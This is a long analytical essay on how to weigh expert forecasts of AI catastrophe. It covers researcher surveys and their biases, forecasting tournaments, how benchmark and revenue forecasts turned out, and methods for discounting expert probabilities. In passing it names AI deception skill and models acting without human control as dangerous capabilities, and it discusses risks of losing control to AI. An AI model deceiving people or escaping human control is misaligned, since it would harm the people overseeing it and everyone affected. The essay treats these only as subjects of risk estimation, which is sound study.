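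Career choice may also bias AI authors. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that people who chose to work on AI may be inclined to underestimate its dangers. They surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares about his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and based one question on the first in the table of AI authors' answers. On that question, the audience's median answer before the talk was already about ten times the AI authors' median.

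Kestin and Soares attribute this mainly to the audience and the way they asked the question. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and most worked outside universities or had retired. The question told them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, and they had to pick one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. Only one range, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", lay below 5%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. AI had also advanced a lot since 2023. The study can't separate these effects, but it shows that an estimate means little unless you know who gave it.

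The audience's median estimate rose to between 60% and 80% after about an hour of talk and discussion. Most people didn't change their answer, and none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs. Newcomers changed their answers most, which is a reason to be careful with estimates from anyone who has recently heard only one side argued well.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. The panel gave "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or designing weapons, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. At first sight, these specialists seem far more worried than the AI authors, who gave a median of 5% with no time limit.

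A catastrophe in the study by Saeri and colleagues could be a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion or a comparable harm to society. Unemployment or environmental damage could cost that much without threatening the survival of the species, so an expert could accept every number in the study and still think extinction very unlikely. The 21.5% is also a mean, so the fairer comparison is with the AI authors' 16.2%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

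### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Since 85% of the AI authors who received the 2023 survey didn't respond, its results could be misleading if those who did were unusually worried. About 1,560 respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is 58% of those who answered the question but only about 8% of everyone the team reached. Applying the results to AI authors in general assumes that nonrespondents have roughly the same views as respondents.

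To make this more likely, Grace and colleagues described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. They also tested whether money would help by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the researchers offered it to everyone.

They then looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, women were 66% as likely, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in its 2019 survey, whose respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it) and were more likely to work in universities.

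This fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that the survey would attract more junior people. She ignored her invitation in 2023, and told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She seems to be right about who responds, but that may not have changed the results much. The median was 5% in both industry and universities. People who had studied in Asia were slightly less likely to respond and had a median of 10%, so including more of them would have raised the estimates. Mitchell also objected that the team left out conferences on AI ethics, and comparing the people they did invite doesn't address that objection.

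Worried researchers could also have been more likely to finish the survey, but 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that even if every missing answer had come from the least worried people, the median would still be 5%. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left before answering any. Extinction first came up on the third page, so AI Impacts thinks many of them left before seeing it.

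AI Impacts' best evidence that activists didn't skew its survey is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines. Someone who has hardly considered the subject is unlikely to have joined the survey to spread a warning about it. But this evidence also strengthens the criticism that many respondents were guessing. If the median is the same among people who have barely thought about the question, it can't owe much to expertise.

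### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear a catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume the existence of a machine that not all researchers expect to be built. He also doubted that most respondents were performing "a careful risk analysis".

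His objection to the assumption applies to the question about long-run outcomes, which had the lowest mean of the four. The three direct questions about extinction didn't tell people to assume such a machine, so the assumption can't explain the headline figure. His more general complaint is harder to dismiss, because a question about extinction makes people consider it, and the difference between answers to the 2023 survey and to the open questions from London suggests that many wouldn't have raised it themselves. But pollsters have to name an event to learn how likely people think it is.

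Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it never specified how or when AI would cause extinction, or what the AI would be able to do. Respondents may have had very different events in mind, from engineered viruses to a slow loss of political control. But naming a mechanism may raise people's estimates, since the question about losing control was the most specific of the three and drew the highest answers.

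Some critics are suspicious of the survey's funders, several of whom support effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI. Grace replies that such money is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. She has also written a detailed case against the view that AI will destroy humanity. She says the survey is useful because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that. The survey supports this modest claim even if the 5% figure is inaccurate.

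### Is there a consensus to reverse?

If a majority counts as a consensus, the 2023 survey found consensus on several points. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones. At least 64% gave some chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 58% gave it a chance of 5% or more. Only the question about losing control had a majority, of 51%, for a chance of 10% or more.

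Most of the AI researchers surveyed agreed that the risk isn't zero but disagreed on whether it is 1%, 5% or 50%. They also disagreed on which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing a slower one and 38% a faster one. In answer to another question, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

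More information may not lead AI researchers to agree about the risk. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about it. They think differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement.

Opinion may have moved since 2023. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But a researcher could support that because of a 2% risk or a 50% one. In September 2026, CBS News reported one person's estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the researcher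 Paul Christiano warned the same month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. These warnings show that some experts are very worried, but some were also very worried in 2023, when one survey respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

A reversal would mean something different for each of the shared claims. To overturn the belief that the risk isn't zero, someone would have to show that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible. Overturning the belief that good outcomes are more likely than bad would mean that AI is more dangerous than most of its researchers think. The call for more safety research could fail as a medical practice does, if the research turned out not to make AI safer. The 5% is the midpoint of widely differing estimates rather than a shared claim, and many of the researchers on either side of it already think it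 is wrong.

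## How have forecasts about AI turned out so far?

Nobody can yet score the AI authors' 5% estimate, but experts have also forecast AI systems' test scores, AI companies' revenues and when particular abilities would arrive. Enough of those forecasts have reached their target dates to judge how accurate they were.

### Dates for human-level AI

Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, expected human-level AI much too early. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and in 1967 Minsky expected researchers to have largely solved the problem within a generation. Both were wrong by decades. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from 1950. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. The experts' predictions were similar to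 those of non-experts, and to predictions whose dates had already passed.

Later researchers asked many experts for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of it by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The surveys of AI authors used a harder test, machines that can do every task. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023.

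The date moved by only one year over six years, then by 13 years in the single year between the last two surveys, during which ChatGPT came out. The date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. If one year of news can move an estimate by 13 years, the earlier estimate was probably based on little evidence. The revision doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong, since nobody knows the true date.

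Some of the researchers' short-term forecasts have already failed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, noted that respondents expected AI to reach many milestones within ten years, so checking those forecasts would show how reliable individual experts were. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, researchers thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily googled questions better than an expert.

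Forecasts of test scores were too low as well. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on two benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. Forecasts were too low again in his contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

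### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, began a much broader test called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, disease or long-run risks in general. They first made forecasts alone. Then they debated in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams, revising their forecasts until the end of October.

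Survey respondents usually have nothing to gain from being right. But according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers here offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. They also rewarded people for writing persuasive reasons that helped others forecast better.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used a method called reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. As Rose Hadshar explains in a post she wrote with the institute, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question they will never see answered. But it can't expose a mistake that everyone shares, because someone who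 predicts the shared mistake will score well.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
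| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 according to the experts'. Those figures overstate how wrong both groups were, because language models got better at all four tasks for many of the same reasons. The forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. Still, both groups clearly expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

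Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect fast change.

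Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

Yet the individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The questions favoured these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many energy experts didn't beat trend extrapolation either, although in their field it often predicted too little change.

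### Does a good record favour one view of the risk?

The tournament also produced these median estimates of the danger from AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
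| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' 3% covers fewer outcomes than the AI authors' 5%. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would count towards the 5% but not the 3%. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and they may have been unusually worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

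Months of debate did little to bring the two groups together. One possible reason is that they disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and the organisers checked this in a survey afterwards. They asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as deeply. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The new question was about extinction from any cause, so the comparison is rough.)

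By their own reasoning, superforecasters who underestimated AI progress should now be more worried. But even if they became certain of AGI by 2070, their median risk estimate would be about 1%, well below the experts' 6%. Most of the disagreement must be about what such machines would do, and benchmark scores don't provide direct evidence about that.

The institute had hoped that participants' accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the forecasters' records are not a reason to prefer either the 0.38% estimate or the 3% one. This could change as more questions are answered, since the 38 were about many subjects besides AI and covered less than three years.

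Forecasters with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other people's answers well, did give lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts, who numbered only five, it was 0.24%. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

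The two groups disagreed much less about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each.

### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. For its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the next twelve months, and the research group Epoch AI helped score the answers. The 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance that this would end extremely badly at more than 10%.

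| Benchmark | Best score around the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

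The forecasts were good overall. The median was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for the other two, including Cybench, where the miss was largest at 20 percentage points. Some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. Others knew the test was hard and didn't look at how fast scores were rising.

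The respondents were very worried about AI, but their forecasts for the year did not consistently exaggerate how fast it would improve, which people with such worries are sometimes accused of doing. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The respondents forecast revenue much less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already months old, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans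 to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which sends regular questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. The first three rounds of questions showed no sign that the industry experts predicted faster progress than the other experts. Out of 408 comparisons between the groups of experts, 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

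The panel has often underestimated near-term progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader replied that this version of the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and four earlier models had together solved three. The 33% score still came five years earlier than the median expert expected, but progress was less sudden than the percentages suggest.

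In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

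In the same round, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, this time defined as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that agreement an 80% chance, so their forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%.

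The superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been the more sceptical group. Over the panel's first nine months, their average forecast of how much AI will change society by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts'. So the superforecasters' excessive caution in 2022 doesn't show that they are still too cautious.

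Numerical forecasts from a panel can still be ambiguous. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Readers objected that the institute had actually asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the closest to reality. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid" may think it almost certain that a majority won't, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report. The AGI question avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that most of the panel will agree.

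### Eighteen months of surprises

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who is a member of the panel, compared many forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better but were also too low. He found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that someone who allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have done well.

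Todd forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI systems had passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. Todd cites an early result from the 2024 round of the AI authors' survey, in which the median researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Todd credits OpenAI with solving one, about the equations of fluid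 flow, in September 2026. Aaronson reported that Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's models that November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd chose which forecasts to include and graded his own among them, so his ranking of the groups is only approximate. Many of the misses have a common cause, which is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd's early forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts would have looked too bold. Todd and Epoch AI are also describing different people. The respondents to the 2025 survey were enthusiasts who already expected very fast progress, and they were about right on average, while most of the people Todd scored had expected less.

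At least one well-known forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superhuman within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) check their own scenario and find that by the end of 2025 its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best was 74.5%. Revenue was the exception, with OpenAI's at about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. In July 2026, they raised their 65% estimate to about 75%.

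Their dates have moved a lot since. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) brought forward the forecast date by which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI would replace human AI researchers too before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all thought this would probably happen during 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They were responding to new evidence, including METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Good forecasters should update in this way, but anyone who relies on such a date should expect it to change again within months.

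### From test scores to real effects

Almost all the scored forecasts are about benchmarks or revenue, and high benchmark scores may exaggerate AI's effects outside the test. Epoch AI gives RE-Bench as an example. Its tasks are tidy, with quick feedback on whether an attempt worked, while real AI research involves many jobs at once and millions of lines of code. A system can therefore beat human experts on RE-Bench without being able to do their job. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests, and some employ people just to raise the scores.

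The wider economy fits this argument so far. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. So people underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests but were about right about how little the economy would change. The best evidence against the argument is revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for rather than test scores. Customers spent about twice as much on AI in 2025 as even the enthusiasts expected. But this shows only that they find AI worth paying for, and a company can spend heavily on a tool before the tool changes how much the company produces.

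Few scored questions bear on how dangerous AI is. In the 2025 survey, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models' abilities. Their median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting without human control and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but respondents clearly underestimated how much AI could help a novice to make a weapon. However, the ratings describe what a model could help someone do, and a model can have a dangerous ability for years without anyone using it to cause a disaster.

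Nobody has tested the forecasts of catastrophe, and we will learn very slowly how accurate they are if we only wait. Suppose someone trusts the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts equally, and AI has not killed a tenth of humanity by 2050. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.27% chance and the experts gave it 95%. After 28 years, the person's trust in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to 51%.

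## What does a record of error do to a stated probability?

Nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so people who want to correct them have to use experts' record on other subjects. They need a rule for turning past errors into a new probability. The rule has to include something to replace the part of the expert judgment they set aside, because trusting experts less doesn't by itself produce a new estimate.

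### The mixture rule

Suppose experts give an event a probability p, and a listener thinks there is a chance r that their judgment is unreliable, meaning that it carries no information about the event. If the judgment is reliable, the listener should believe p. If it isn't, the listener should use the fallback probability, q. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives the mixture rule:

new estimate = (1 − r) × p + r × q

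The same rule can also take the form p + r × (q − p). The estimate starts at p and moves towards q, and r sets how much of the distance it covers. Here are the results for the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gives to extinction or a similar loss of control:

| Chance that the judgment is unreliable (r) | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| 40% | 3.0% | 23% |

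Both values of r are medical reversal rates, used here only as examples. The lower one includes only reversals that later reviews confirmed. Greater distrust of AI researchers lowers the estimate in the first column and raises it in the second, because the fallbacks differ. If the fallback is 5%, the experts' record doesn't change the estimate.

The simplest version of the argument from past reversals cuts a stated 5% probability of catastrophe by two fifths, to 3%. This assumes that the probability is zero if AI researchers don't know what they are talking about, which doesn't follow from their ignorance.

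Even with a fallback of zero, discounting a 5% estimate changes it little unless the discount is extreme. To get down to 0.1%, a listener would have to be 98% sure that the researchers' judgment is worthless. A discount can raise the estimate by much more, since a 40% discount towards certain disaster would give 43%.

The choice of p can matter more than the discount. The researchers' mean answer to the same question was about 16%, and discounting that by 40% towards 0.1% leaves almost 10%, twice the undiscounted median. There is some reason to prefer the median, which avoids a bias that affects the mean. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that random error pushes an average towards 50%, because someone whose real view is 1% can easily overshoot by ten points but can't undershoot by more than one.

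### What to fall back on

In some cases the fallback is obvious. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He would be much less confident, since programmers introduce serious bugs far more often than once in a billion models. His doubts about the model would move him back towards 50%, where he would have started without it. But for someone who holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, the estimate of one in a billion is already the fallback. Doubts about how the lottery works are no reason to raise it, because although the draw may be rigged, nobody has reason to think it is rigged for this player.

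AI has no starting point that everyone accepts. Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a radical technology, and that society should go ahead with it. Under the mixture rule, complete unpredictability means that r is 100%, so the new estimate is q, but Cowen doesn't give a value for q. Alexander criticises him for this in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, and says that a statement we know nothing about should get a probability of 50%.

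That can't be a general rule either. AI might kill everyone, it might leave people alive but permanently powerless, or people might stay in charge. Someone who knew nothing about these outcomes couldn't give each of them 50%, because only one can happen. Dividing the probability equally among the outcomes doesn't help, since the answer then depends on how finely we divide them. Alexander himself makes this objection to people who list a hundred possible futures and conclude that extinction has a 1% chance.

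The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues that strong claims about the far future should start from very low probabilities. There are countless such claims, and most of them exclude each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. His joke example is a future in which everyone has to listen to endless Christmas carols, which he might put below 1 in 10^100. He mainly targets the combined claim that extinction risk is high this century, will soon fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He also thinks a large near-term risk from AI is implausible before anyone has argued for it. But an AI catastrophe is only one part of the combined claim, so it should start from a higher probability than the whole. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree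 about what is implausible at the outset, and that neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

Ignorance alone doesn't justify a probability of 50% or of almost zero. Someone who sets aside the AI researchers' estimate still knows other things, such as what companies are trying to build and how earlier machines turned out. Their replacement estimate could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on which past cases they compare AI with.

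The fallback should also reflect the direction in which experts tend to err. q should be above 5% if AI researchers underestimate risk, as NASA's managers did with the Shuttle, and below 5% if they overestimate it, as the Asilomar biologists did with recombinant DNA.

### Tiny probabilities and flawed arguments

Doubt about experts matters most when they give a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound, and they write the mixture rule as:

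P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it isn't. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million. The report's figure adds only one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times that figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

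Their real example is a safety study of a particle collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had calculated that each year of running the collider carried a chance below two in a billion of creating a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. The physicists' argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the risk they calculated.

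The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than before. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

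One objection to the method is that a flawed argument could have overstated the risk as easily as understated it. Ord and colleagues answer that almost any fallback estimate is higher than one in a billion, so doubt about such a low figure will nearly always raise it. By the same reasoning, doubt about a near-certainty will nearly always lower it. This reasoning doesn't work for a 5% estimate, because plausible fallbacks lie both above and below it.

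Another objection is that the method might prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. They also concede that their argument might be wrong, but show that this changes little. Even with a 90% chance that people should take the report at face value, the estimate would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

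They add that the method barely changes moderate probabilities, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the worry that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could justify forbidding almost anything. It argues that this worry hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

That is true of most AI researchers' estimates but not of everyone's. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 was one in a million, while the AI experts' was 200 in a million. Allowing a 1% chance that the experts are right triples the superforecasters' estimate, to about three in a million. Allowing a 1% chance that the superforecasters are right lowers the experts' estimate only from 200 to 198 in a million. Experts' general fallibility therefore matters much more for estimates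 very close to 0% or 100% than for an estimate of 5%.

### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues had no record of how often risk assessments contain serious flaws, so they looked at errors in other work. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 of every 100,000 papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it.

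Ord and colleagues base their estimate of errors in simple arithmetic on hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose roughly 1% to 2% of the time. Risk analysts probably have more time to check their work, but they seem unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more reliable, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

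These rates are hard to apply to a new argument. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that rates may differ by field, with physicists perhaps making fewer errors than researchers in more applied fields. A bigger difficulty is that many errors don't affect the conclusion. Most of those in the two journals came from rounding or copying numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, nevertheless uses such figures to suggest a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a newer and more powerful machine near Geneva, is in error. If the chance of a serious flaw were one in 10, and the chance of disaster given a flaw stayed at one in a thousand, the risk would be one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Retractions, by contrast, understate the rate of serious errors because some go unnoticed.

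Arithmetic slips are also only one kind of error. Ord and colleagues distinguish an argument's calculations from its model and from the theory behind the model. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years. The fault was in his theory rather than his arithmetic, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm. Estimates of AI risk usually involve little calculation, so if they are wrong, the reason is more likely to resemble Kelvin's than a hospital's dosing error, and nobody has a good estimate of how often errors like Kelvin's occur.

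### Correcting overconfidence

The mixture rule treats a judgment as either reliable or worthless, but many experts give probabilities that are informative though too extreme. The usual correction adjusts these probabilities on the log-odds scale.

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here −2.94. Even odds, a 50% chance, have log odds of zero. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe a common correction that multiplies the log odds by a factor γ and adds a constant. If we choose the constant so that one probability, the anchor, stays the same, the formula becomes:

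new log odds = γ × log odds of p + (1 − γ) × log odds of the anchor

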